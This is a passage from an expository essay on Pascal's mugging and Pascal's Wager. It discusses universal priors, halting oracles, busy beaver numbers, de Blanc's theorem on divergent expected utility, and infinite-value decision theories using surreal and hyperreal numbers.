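One repair is to allow hypotheses that contain halting oracles. The guardian could then start with a list of programs that can call an oracle, give the shorter ones more weight, and come to believe the aliens. But Turing's argument applies to these programs too. If one of them could determine whether any program of its own kind stops, someone could write another that called it and did the opposite of what it predicted. The new prior therefore gives probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem for programs with oracles, and the aliens could offer that box next. Dai points out that the same problem arises whatever type of computer the prior uses.

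Dai had earlier proposed to skip all these levels by measuring an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory, instead of its shortest program. The resulting prior still assigns probability zero to a device that can decide whether any statement of set theory is true, because no description in the language of set theory defines such a device. Dai finds the device very unlikely but not completely impossible, and wonders whether the formalism or our intuitions are wrong.

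Dai (2009) gives a more general argument in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Let P be any probability distribution over the whole numbers, and let n be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. This description of n is short, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give n a much higher probability. P does not, so P is not such a prior, and the argument works against any P that someone can define. In the discussion, Abram Demski asked whether description length should be the only thing that matters, and suspected that n is not well defined. Dai answered that n is well defined whenever P is.

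In practice, a payer could add the missing hypothesis by hand, giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the aliens' box being a true oracle and dividing the rest among ordinary programs. This satisfies regularity for one promise, but the payer would have to think of the stronger box before the aliens offered it.

### How well the prior predicts

Yudkowsky replied to Dai in 2009 that the universal prior does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to predict at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, including the methods of people who believe in uncomputable things.

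The guarantee follows from the fact that the universal prior M amounts to a weighted average of all such methods. Let Q be one of them, and suppose that its program takes *k* bits, so that its weight in the average is about 1/2^*k*. None of the other terms can be negative, so for every string *x*,

M(*x*) ≥ Q(*x*) / 2^*k*

If a predictor gave probability *p* to what happened, count −log2 *p* as its loss, in bits. A confident correct prediction then costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

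loss of M ≤ loss of Q + *k*

The proof assumes nothing about where *x* came from, so the bound holds even if *x* lists the answers of a true halting oracle.

Suppose a human believes in the boxes and has a prediction method that takes 1,000 bits to write down. If the human gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 while the guardian gives it 0.5, the human gains 0.986 bits on the guardian per answer. The gap can grow at that rate for at most about 1,015 answers, or six weeks at one answer an hour. The human may also use the box for other predictions, such as which conjectures mathematicians will prove, but the guardian's hypotheses include programs that read the box's past answers and use them in the same way.

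This guarantee depends on how the game scores predictions. *Does Solomonoff always win*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game in which each player calls the next bit as 0 or 1 and wins or loses a dollar. If each bit is the opposite of the guardian's call, the guardian loses every round. The winnings of a player who always calls 0 and another who always calls 1 add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them has lost nothing overall. The guardian's probabilities approach one half, so its losses in bits stay close to those of someone tossing a coin. It loses money because the rules force it to make a call, so even a tiny error in its probabilities can lose it a whole dollar.

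Yudkowsky objected that such a sequence requires an adversary with more computing power than the guardian, which is not a normal situation. The post answers that nobody can show that such situations are rare without a prior over all of mathematics, including uncomputable universes. Dai added that the guarantee covers only computable reasoners, and that people who could use uncomputable physics in their thinking might do better.

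### What a buyer could check

A buyer wants the box's answers to be true but can't check all of them. If the box answers "halts", the buyer can confirm it, given enough time, by running the program until it stops. Running the program can't confirm the answer "never halts", because the program might stop at the next step. Button (2009), in *SAD Computers and Two Versions of the Church–Turing Thesis*, gives the example of a program that searches the whole numbers for one with some property. The program reports success if it finds such a number, but it never reaches a point where it can report that there is none.

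Some "never halts" answers have proofs, and a true oracle could help the buyer find them. The buyer could write a program that searches for a proof whose first bit is 1 and halts only if it finds one, ask the box whether that program halts, and then do the same for each later bit. But no reliable set of axioms can prove every true "never halts" answer. If one could, an ordinary program could solve the halting problem by running the given program while searching for a proof that it never halts.

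A fraud could take advantage of this. Suppose a box runs each program for 10^30 steps, spends just as long searching for a proof, and answers "never halts" if it finds nothing. The box would be an ordinary, very fast computer, but buyers with much weaker computers and less mathematics might never catch it in a mistake.

For most buyers, though, the fraudulent box would be nearly as useful as a real one. A family that asks one question an hour for a century asks 876,600 questions, and it needs the box to be right only about those. The guardian can give that a high credence, so its zero credence in a true oracle is a poor reason to ban the sale.

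The zero matters more if the payoff depends on the whole claim. Suppose the aliens promise 1,000 quadrillion happy days to anyone who buys a box that would answer every possible question correctly. The guardian gives this promise no value, however good the box's record. A buyer who gave the box one chance in a million of being a true oracle, and trusted the aliens to pay, would value the promise at a trillion days. Good prediction does not settle which of them is right, because no finite series of answers can show that the box would answer every question correctly.

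### Spacetimes with room for an endless computation

General relativity might permit a machine that solves the halting problem. Clocks on different paths through spacetime can record different amounts of time between the same two meetings. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can follow a path on which its own clock runs for ever, while its user takes a finite time to reach a point where signals from every part of that path can arrive. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the user reaches that point and finds no signal, the program never stops.

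*The Halting Problem is Soluble in Malament-Hogarth Spacetimes* (Stannett, 2026) verified this reasoning with the proof checker Isabelle. The user waits the same amount of time whatever the program is. The verification shows what would follow if such paths existed, but not whether they do.

In *A proof of the Geroch–Horowitz–Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture*, Etesi (2012) finds such paths in several exact solutions of Einstein's equations, including the one for a rotating black hole. But there are indirect signs that small disturbances would destroy the region the user has to reach. Etesi suggests that any physical device more powerful than an ordinary computer may have to be unstable in this way. Button adds that the computer would need energy forever, memory that grows without limit, and parts that never wear out.

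Quantum effects create a further obstacle, according to Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*. In ordinary flat spacetime, a user can gain time on a computer by accelerating while the computer coasts. But accelerating through empty space exposes the user to heat, which physicists call the Unruh effect. If the user can survive temperatures up to *T*, and the trip takes a time τ by the user's clock, the computer's running time can be longer than τ by at most a factor α, where

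ln α ≤ π*T*τ

in units that set the constants of nature to 1. This factor is finite for any finite temperature, so it never gives the computer unlimited time. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in a range of other spacetimes.

The limit is loose. At room temperature, the formula would allow a factor with about 50 trillion digits in one second, and the user would run out of energy for accelerating long before reaching it. The argument also relies partly on conjectures about quantum gravity, and it leaves out people who travel as pure information at the speed of light and so experience no time on the way. The argument is a good reason to give the aliens' claim a very low credence, but it does not justify the guardian's credence of zero.

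### Busy beaver promises

The universal prior has the opposite trouble with promises that are merely very large. Let BB(*n*) be the largest number that any program of at most *n* bits prints before it stops. Only finitely many such programs exist, and those that never stop do not count, so BB(*n*) is a definite, finite number. Mathematicians call numbers of this kind busy beaver numbers, after a 1962 paper by Tibor Radó. A common version counts the steps that simple machines with a given number of internal states take before they stop. The record for five states is 47,176,870 steps, which nobody proved until 2024.

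BB(*n*) eventually exceeds every function that a program can calculate. Suppose *f* is such a function. A program that contains the number *n* and the instructions for *f* can print *f*(*n*) + 1. The instructions have a fixed length, and the number of bits needed to write *n* grows only with its logarithm, so for large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. BB(*n*) is at least as large as any number such a program prints, so it is larger than *f*(*n*). Therefore, no program can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*.

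Dai used the busy beaver numbers, BB(n), to show that the guardian can bet badly even without an adversary. A sequence has BB(1) ones and then a zero, BB(2) ones and then a zero, BB(4) ones and then a zero, and so on. A bet on 0 pays one unit if it is right, while a bet on 1 always pays 1/2^100. A human who understands the sequence soon learns to bet on 1 every time, because the wait for the next zero is so long. The guardian gives a zero a probability above 1/2^100 at some easily described places, such as when a run of ones reaches twice the length of the previous run, so it bets on 0 there, and it never stops making such mistakes.

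Suppose the mugger promises Pascal BB(1,000) happy days. Some ordinary program of at most 1,000 bits prints that number. A computer that ran it and then simulated that many happy days would keep the promise, given enough time and memory. But no computer could deliver BB(*n*) days for whatever *n* Pascal chose. Pascal would have trouble checking even the single promise. If someone found a program of 1,000 bits that printed a larger number than the days he received, he would know the mugger had cheated him. To confirm that he had received them all, he would have to know that every program still running would either never stop or print a smaller number.

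Pentashagon (2013), in *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a mugger who, for five dollars, will run any program the payer chooses on a machine more powerful than any computer. He will add one unit to the payer's utility for each bit the program writes before stopping. If it never stops, he keeps the money. Pentashagon argues that discounting the offer by its size does not help, because BB(*n*) outgrows any discount the payer could calculate. A commenter objected that a positive probability multiplied by BB(*n*) is positive but might be worth less than five dollars. That is true for any particular *n*, but this mugger lets the payer make *n* as large as they like.

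Pentashagon also suggests asking the mugger to lend the five dollars and deduct repayment, with astronomical interest, from the reward. A mugger who can deliver the reward should find this attractive.

Yudkowsky commented that this problem arises if the mugger might have an ordinary computer of unlimited size, even without an uncomputable machine. This is because the size of what a hypothesis describes can grow as fast as BB(*n*) while its description grows one bit at a time.

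### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) turned this observation into a theorem about a single choice. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) gives a later version for a person who acts and observes repeatedly. In that paper, an "environment" is a rule that determines what the person observes after each series of acts. The theorem rests on two main assumptions.

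The first condition is that every computable environment must have a probability above zero, and a program must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. The universal prior meets this condition because a description of *L* bits guarantees a probability of at least 1/2^*L*.

The other assumption is that utility depends on what the person observes and is "computably unbounded", meaning that for any number *m*, a program can find a series of observations that guarantees a utility of at least *m*. Pascal's utility meets this condition if he values each happy day equally and can tell when he is having one.

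The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. For each *n*, take the program of at most *n* bits that prints BB(*n*), and build an environment E*n* around it. E*n* first reproduces everything the person has observed so far. It then runs the program, finds a series of observations worth at least BB(*n*), and supplies them whatever the person does.
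2. The instructions for building an environment around a program are always the same. Apply them to every program of at most *n* bits, and calculate the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of each result. Let 1/*q*(*n*) be the smallest of these bounds. There are finitely many programs to go through, so a program can calculate *q*(*n*).
3. BB(*n*) outgrows every function that a program can calculate, so BB(*n*) is larger than *q*(*n*) once *n* is large enough.
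4. E*n* has a probability of at least 1/*q*(*n*) and a utility of at least BB(*n*). It therefore adds more than 1 to the expected utility. The person's past observations cannot have lowered its probability, because E*n* predicted them all with certainty.
5. This is true for every large *n*, and the utilities rise without limit, so infinitely many different environments each add more than 1. The gains add up to infinity.

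If the possible losses add up to a finite total, the expected utility is infinite. If utility is also computably unbounded below, the same construction gives infinitely many losses of more than 1, and the expected utility is undefined.

The theorem holds for every policy the person might follow, so Pascal's expected utility is infinite or undefined whether he keeps his wallet or hands it over. The mugger cannot show that paying is better, but expected utility theory also gives Pascal no reason to refuse, or to prefer any act to any other. The problem would exist even if he had never met the mugger, and one reader of Pentashagon's post called this version the scariest.

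Pascal also cannot assume that the enormous gains and losses cancel, because Yudkowsky points out that new evidence could upset any balance between them. The leverage penalty avoids the theorem only because it makes the probability of affecting BB(*n*) people fall as fast as BB(*n*) rises, so the probability has no positive computable lower bound.

### Ways out and their costs

De Blanc lists several assumptions that a person could give up, including that utility depends only on observations. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the proof, because it resembles supposing that people care only about their perceptions of family and friends. Without it, the theorem no longer applies, but the expected utility might still be infinite, and a more general theorem might cover the new case. Bostrom's Pascal would gain little from giving it up, because the happy days he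 wants are experiences.

Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is someone who values a series of observations by its complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program of *n* bits cannot print anything with a complexity much above *n*, so the rewards grow far more slowly than BB(*n*). But this person would prefer random noise to a long and happy life, and could not in general calculate how good a given series was.

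Pascal could also exclude some computable environments, such as every one that takes more than 10^120 steps to run. He would then be certain that a physical limit holds, which is hard to justify, and he would give probability zero to promises that an ordinary computer could keep if it had enough time.

De Blanc suggests that the simplest approach may be to bound utility. The 2007 paper shows that, in its setting, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. But bounding utility leads to the strange behaviour near the cap that Beckstead and Thomas describe. According to *Evaluating the Infinite*, other decision theorists keep unbounded utility and have found new ways to rank prospects without giving them numerical expected values. Pascal would then need one of these rankings to decide whether to hand over his wallet.

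Recent work on ideal agents also leads to a bound on utility. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a version of the universal prior and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to agents with other aims. To ensure that a best policy exists, they require utility to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history must determine its value as closely as desired.

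Continuity implies a bound if there are only finitely many possible acts and observations at each step, as in their model. Suppose utility had no bound, so that for any number, some history was worth more. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, at least one of them must leave the possible value unlimited. The same is true of every later step. Following these steps for ever gives a single history. No beginning of that history, however long, limits the possible value, so the utility function is not continuous. Pascal values happy days without limit, which an agent with a continuous utility function could not do in this model.

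Wyeth and Hutter also describe a difficulty that the halting problem creates inside the prior. Some programs print a few observations and then nothing more, and no general method can identify and remove them all. The agent therefore has to assign a value to the missing steps. In one example, a safe act gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky act gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the observations. Successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the safe policy is worth 1. If the end of observations means death and no further reward, the risky policy is worth 2/3. If it only means that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, the agent might assume the worst possible reward, 1, for each missing step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent should switch to it.

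The universal prior assigns probability zero to the mugger's promise to deliver BB(*n*) happy days for every *n* that Pascal might name, and no number of successful deliveries can raise it. But an ordinary program could keep a promise of BB(*n*) days for one particular large *n*, and the prior gives that promise so much weight that, if utility is unbounded, its expected value exceeds that of any wallet. Replacing the prior with one that allows halting oracles would let Pascal believe the general promise, but it would make the problem of large expected values worse. Programs that can consult an oracle can compute functions that grow faster than BB(*n*), and de Blanc's argument applies to those functions as well.

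## Promises of infinite happiness

In de Blanc's theorem, each possible reward is finite and only their sum is infinite. A promisor can also offer infinite happiness directly, as in the wager that the real Blaise Pascal described in his *Pensées* (1670). He held that people cannot know whether God exists but have to bet one way or the other. Someone who bets on God stakes something finite and, if God exists, wins "an infinity of an infinitely happy life".

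The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* presents the argument as a table, in which *a*, *b* and *c* can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* |

If *p* is a person's credence that God exists, then

expected utility of wagering for God = *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *a* = ∞

expected utility of wagering against God = *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is finite

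The calculation uses the extended real numbers, which are the real numbers together with ∞ and −∞. Adding any real number to ∞, or multiplying ∞ by any positive real number, gives ∞. But 0 × ∞ = 0, so both bets have finite expected utility for someone whose credence is zero.

The same table applies to a mugger who promises infinitely many happy days in exchange for a wallet. Paying has infinite expected value whether Pascal's credence in the promise is 1/2, 1 in 10 quadrillion or 1 in a googolplex. A small enough credence would let him keep his wallet if the promise were finite, but no positive real credence is small enough when the promise is infinite, so the decision depends only on whether his credence is zero.

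### Tossing a coin over it

Infinite expected utility turns out to be too easy to get. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If *f* is the finite expected utility of not wagering, the toss is worth

1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × *f* = ∞

which is as much as wagering outright. Hájek and Jackson give the same calculation for a person who will wager only if one particular ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets:

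1/1,000,000 × ∞ + 999,999/1,000,000 × *f* = ∞

If the mugger's promise of infinite happiness gives paying him infinite expected value, then any plan that leaves some chance of paying has infinite expected value too. Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies. Duff raised this objection in 1986, and Hájek extended it in 2003 to perhaps any act at all. If Pascal refuses the mugger and goes to buy soup, there is some chance that he will change his mind and run back to pay. Buying soup therefore also has infinite expected value, and expected utility theory gives him no reason to prefer paying. At most, he should avoid an act that leaves no chance of his ever paying.

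The obvious reply is that a higher chance of an infinite good is better than a lower one. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a choice between a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of infinite utility, in which everyone should take the 0.9. Schlesinger and Golding each turned this into the rule that, when the stakes are infinite, one should choose the option with the highest probability of the infinite good. Under this rule, Pascal should pay outright instead of tossing a coin to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*, Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc because it lacks the foundations that support maximising expected utility.

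The rule also leaves some easy choices undecided. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, describe three bets on a fair coin that all pay infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 and the third costs 10,000. The second bet is clearly the best and the third the worst, but all three have infinite expected utility and the same chance of the infinite prize.

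Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, responds to the problem of mixed strategies by measuring utilities relative to one another. As *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* explains, the infinite good counts as 1 and any finite good counts as 0, because even a tiny chance of the infinite good would be better. Wagering for God is then worth *p*, tossing a coin over it is worth *p*/2, and doing neither is worth 0. This gives a systematic basis for preferring higher chances of the infinite good, but it discards all finite differences, so Chen and Rubio's three bets still tie.

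### Rival promises of infinity

Suppose Pascal gives credence *p* to the mugger's promise of infinite happiness and credence *q* to some other being rewarding him infinitely for refusing. Paying is worth *p* × ∞ and refusing is worth *q* × ∞. If *p* and *q* are above zero, both products are ∞, even if *p* is a trillion times *q*. When the promise was finite, Hiller and Hasan needed the two sides to balance almost exactly. Here, paying doesn't come out ahead if Pascal gives any positive credence to a rival. If the rival would also punish payers with infinite misery, the value of paying includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

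In the debate over Pascal's Wager, this is the many-gods objection. Oppy (1990), in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, shows how easy it is to invent rivals. For every whole number *n*, there might be a god who rewards all and only those people who live for exactly *n* years. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes mention a rival that isn't a god, a "supreme pleasure machine" that gives infinite utility whatever people believe. They also point out that rivals cause no problem if they offer only finite rewards or would all accept the same general belief in God.

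One response compares the undecided person to Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good piles of hay, and concludes that picking some god is better than picking none. But one of the possible gods might reward only those who do not wager for him, so picking none could also win the infinite prize.

If Pascal prefers the higher chance of the infinite good, he has to compare *p* with *q*, and evidence matters again. Bartha has proposed another answer, in which people repeatedly shift their credence towards the gods that are better bets. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* discusses a choice between a "jealous" god, who rewards only his own followers, and a "very nice" god, who rewards everyone. Say that each starts with a credence of 1/2. A bet on the jealous god wins whichever exists, so it is worth 1, while a bet on the nice god is worth 1/2. The average is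 3/4. Multiplying each credence by the worth of the bet and dividing by the average gives the jealous god

1/2 × 1 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3

A second round raises this to 6/7, and further rounds bring it as close to 1 as one likes. Bartha argues that reasonable credences should be stable under this process, which would leave the jealous god as the only serious candidate.

This is hard to accept as a way to form beliefs. The person has learned nothing about which god exists, only which would be more dangerous to ignore. A mugger could exploit it by announcing that he rewards only those who pay him. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* adds that the process does not always favour a lone jealous god. Suppose two other gods form a "jealous cartel", each rewarding the followers of either. If all three gods start with a credence of 1/3, one round gives the cartel a combined credence of 4/5. And if some god rewards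 people for refusing to make such calculations, Bartha's procedure does not apply, because that reward is not for betting on any god.

### Zero, a range that includes zero, and no credence

A credence of zero in a promise of infinite happiness removes the infinity from the expected utility, since 0 × ∞ = 0. Oppy says the Wager does not affect convinced atheists, who give God zero credence. Hájek and Jackson reply that such a credence looks dogmatic, because the evidence against God does not seem that decisive. They grant that a person could give God zero credence without being certain that God does not exist, just as a radium atom could decay at exactly noon even though the probability is zero. Such a person should still accept a free bet on God, but Pascal could refuse a mugger whose promise he gives zero credence, because the mugger wants his wallet in return.

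Pascal might instead have no exact credence. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Most people could not answer with a single number, but they might give a range. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considers a person whose opinion about God covers a range that includes zero. Each number in the range is one way of making the opinion precise, and every one except zero makes wagering infinitely better.

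The infinite payoff gives the zero end of Pascal's credence range an odd amount of influence. If his credence in a finite promise of 1,000 quadrillion days ranges from 0 to 1 in 10 quadrillion, the promise's expected value ranges smoothly from 0 to 100 days. If the promise is infinite, every credence in the range except zero gives an infinite expected value. Removing zero from the range would reverse the result, although it would hardly change Pascal's opinion.

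Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, argues that no rational credence in a contingent claim, meaning one that could be true and could be false, has a range that includes zero. A range from just above 0 to 1/100 is allowed, and with such a range the Wager succeeds. Duncan, in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, similarly calls a range that includes zero a form of dogmatism. Many philosophers think that God's existence is either necessary or impossible, and if so, Rinard's conclusion does not apply to it. The conclusion does apply to the mugger's promise, provided that infinite happiness is possible and the mugger is free not to deliver it.

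A person could also have no credence in the promise. Blaise Pascal wrote that reason can decide nothing about God, and Hájek and Jackson compare this to the toss of a coin about which we know nothing. Without a probability, we cannot calculate an expected utility, however large the reward. We can still make some choices without one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a magician tosses a mysterious coin. A bet on heads pays $2 or $1 and a bet on tails pays $0 or $1, so heads is clearly the better bet. The mugger's offer is different, because paying leaves Pascal a day worse off if the man is lying. If Pascal has no credence in the promise, he has no reason to pay, but he also cannot use expected utility to justify refusing.

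### An infinitesimal credence

Oppy thinks that a sceptic about religious knowledge should give each possible god at most an infinitesimal credence, because there are infinitely many possible gods and the sceptic has no reason to favour one over another. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* replies that the sceptic could still give every god an ordinary positive credence unless there are uncountably many. Pascal would find it harder to treat the mugger like all the rivals he can imagine, since only the mugger has made him an offer.

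The extended real numbers contain no infinitesimals, so they cannot show what an infinitesimal credence does to an infinite payoff. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* argues that if we just add an infinitesimal, its product with ∞ has to remain undefined, because no finite answer is better than any other. We need a number system in which infinite numbers have definite sizes. Let ω be a number in such a system that is larger than every real number. Then 1/ω is an infinitesimal.

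Suppose the mugger promises ω happy days and Pascal's credence is 1/ω. The promise is worth

1/ω × ω = 1

happy day, which is exactly what the wallet is worth. The infinity has gone, and Pascal can take the offer or leave it. If the mugger promises 2ω days, the offer is worth two days. If he promises ω^2, it is worth

1/ω × ω^2 = ω

days, which is again more than any finite number. Pascal could lower his credence to 1/ω^2, but the mugger would then promise ω^3.

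As with finite promises, Pascal can let his credence fall as the infinite number grows, but he then has to justify the rate.

Chen and Rubio try to show what an infinitesimal credence would look like in practice. A man has a ticket for salvation and would not sell it for any amount of money. After hearing much evidence that it is a fake, he is willing to sell it for a finite price but not to give it away. They infer that his credence in the ticket has become infinitesimal. That is a possible state of mind, but ordinary evidence, such as a spelling mistake on the ticket, could not produce it by Bayes' rule. If his original credence was a positive real number, only evidence infinitely less likely with a genuine ticket than with a fake one could make it infinitesimal.

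### Infinite numbers that come in different sizes

Chen and Rubio base their decision theory on John Conway's surreal numbers, which include all the real numbers, infinite numbers such as ω, ω − 1 and ω/2, and infinitesimals such as 1/ω. The usual rules of arithmetic apply to them. If salvation is worth ω, then a chance *p* of it is worth *p* × ω, and making that chance depend on a fair coin toss halves its value to *p* × ω/2. The three coin bets are now worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the second correctly ranks highest and the third lowest.

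Rival gods no longer make the calculation useless either. In one example, Zeus gives ω to his followers and −ω to everyone else, Athena gives ω to everyone, and Apollo gives ω to atheists and −ω to everyone else. If there is no god, life is worth 100. A person with credences of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god gets

following Zeus: 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10

atheism: −0.5ω + 0.3ω + 0.1ω + 10 = −0.1ω + 10

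and should follow Zeus. With credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50 and following Zeus only 0.1ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager is coherent but cannot make people religious regardless of their evidence, because the best choice depends on their credences.

However, if Apollo's reward for atheists is infinitely larger than anything Zeus offers or threatens, atheism becomes the best choice even for someone who thinks Zeus is five times as likely as Apollo. In Chen and Rubio's example, atheism stops being the best choice only when the credence in Apollo is an infinitesimal small enough to offset his reward.

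Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* gets similar results with the hyperreals and adds a way to calculate how much an endless life is worth. Suppose each happy day has a value of 1. The running total is 1 after the first day, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Ord uses the whole sequence 1, 2, 3, … to define ω, and so

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω

If every day is worth 2 instead of 1, the running totals are 2, 4, 6, … and the life is worth 2ω. If the first day is worth nothing and every later day is worth 1, the life is worth ω − 1. A chance *p* of *k*ω is worth *p* × *k*ω, so a one-in-a-million chance of taking the Wager is worth a millionth as much as taking it. Ord presents this result as a reply to Hájek's objection.

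The value of an offer of "infinitely many happy days" also depends on when those days come. If only days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are happy, Pascal still gets infinitely many happy days, but the life is worth only about √ω. A one-in-a-trillion chance of being happy every day would be better, because ω divided by a trillion is still larger than √ω.

Some streams of value have no definite total. One example is a life whose days alternate between good and bad, with values 1, −2, 3, −4, and so on. Ord's method gives this life a total of either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on a technical choice in the construction of the hyperreals, and no fact about the life determines that choice. The method adds up finite parts, so it also does not directly give a value to an infinite good that has no parts, such as one moment of infinite bliss.

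These number systems also depart from Blaise Pascal's own view. He wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing, which fits the idea that nothing could improve on salvation. In these systems, however, ω + 1 is larger than ω. Hájek and Jackson mention one possible reply, that salvation may be the best thing possible for human beings even if we can conceive of something better. The problem matters less for the mugger, whose promise doesn't depend on a religious claim that nothing could be better.

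Neither system removes the problem that a positive real credence creates. If Pascal gives the mugger 1 chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering ω happy days, the promise is worth ω divided by 10 quadrillion, which is larger than every finite number. Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical in this sense. His best guess is that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that it may be better to take the long shot but permissible to decline it. This could excuse a donor who prefers to save one life for certain. It helps Pascal less, because he wants to know which choice is better for his own happiness.

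### Whether infinite happiness is possible

Standard utility theory excludes infinite utilities through its continuity axiom, which differs from the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require of an agent's utility function. Suppose Pascal prefers endless happiness to one happy day, and one happy day to nothing. The axiom implies that at some chance of winning, a gamble between endless happiness and nothing is exactly as good as one happy day for certain. But if endless happiness is infinitely good, the gamble is better than the day at every positive real chance and worse at zero, so the two are never equally good.

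The Wager therefore relies on expected utility theory while violating one of the axioms that support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, there is also a gap in the long-run argument for maximising expected utility, which usually relies on a theorem that assumes the expectation is finite. Monton thinks this argument fails for a single short life.

Chen and Rubio would rather weaken the axiom, because they think people can reasonably value some things infinitely more than others. In their example, Theresa has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, each of whom offers his followers a reward worth ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no amount of money could persuade her to switch. If salvation had only a large finite value, some sum would be enough. Their version of the axiom allows infinitesimal chances, so a gamble with a 1/ω chance of ω happy days can be exactly as good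 as one happy day.

A promisor can respect the original axiom by making the reward finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that only finitely many people will ever consider the Wager, so one of their positive credences must be the smallest. A finite reward large enough to persuade the person with that credence would persuade everyone else with a positive credence, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager would be worth only about half as much as wagering outright. The mugger can therefore promise only a finite reward and still get the wallets of everyone whose credence is positive and does not fall as the promise grows.

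Another objection is that a human being could appreciate an infinite reward only to a finite degree. This seems plausible for a single moment of bliss, but an endless life avoids the objection because each day need only be as good as an ordinary happy day. At any given time, however, Pascal would have had only finitely many of these days, so he could never confirm that the mugger had kept the whole promise.

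The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that an endless life might be possible with a finite amount of energy if periods of activity alternated with hibernations that grew exponentially longer. Such a life would contain infinitely many years of experience in total. But if each active period is one happy day and the hibernations last 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, the sleeper would have had only about 30 happy days after a billion days. Ord therefore values such a life at around the logarithm of ω, which is infinite but so much smaller than ω that any positive real-valued probability of being happy every day would be worth more.

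Dyson's plan works only if the universe keeps getting colder, so that each period of activity can use less energy than the one before. Krauss and Starkman calculate that if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, its temperature cannot fall below a certain minimum. Thought would then have to stop after about 10^120 bits, however long the thinker slept between periods of activity.

Pascal cannot be certain that this limit holds or that it applies to the mugger. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in a million chance that it doesn't, and that if it doesn't, there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger would make him happy every day forever. The promise is then worth ω/10^22 happy days, which is still more than any finite number.
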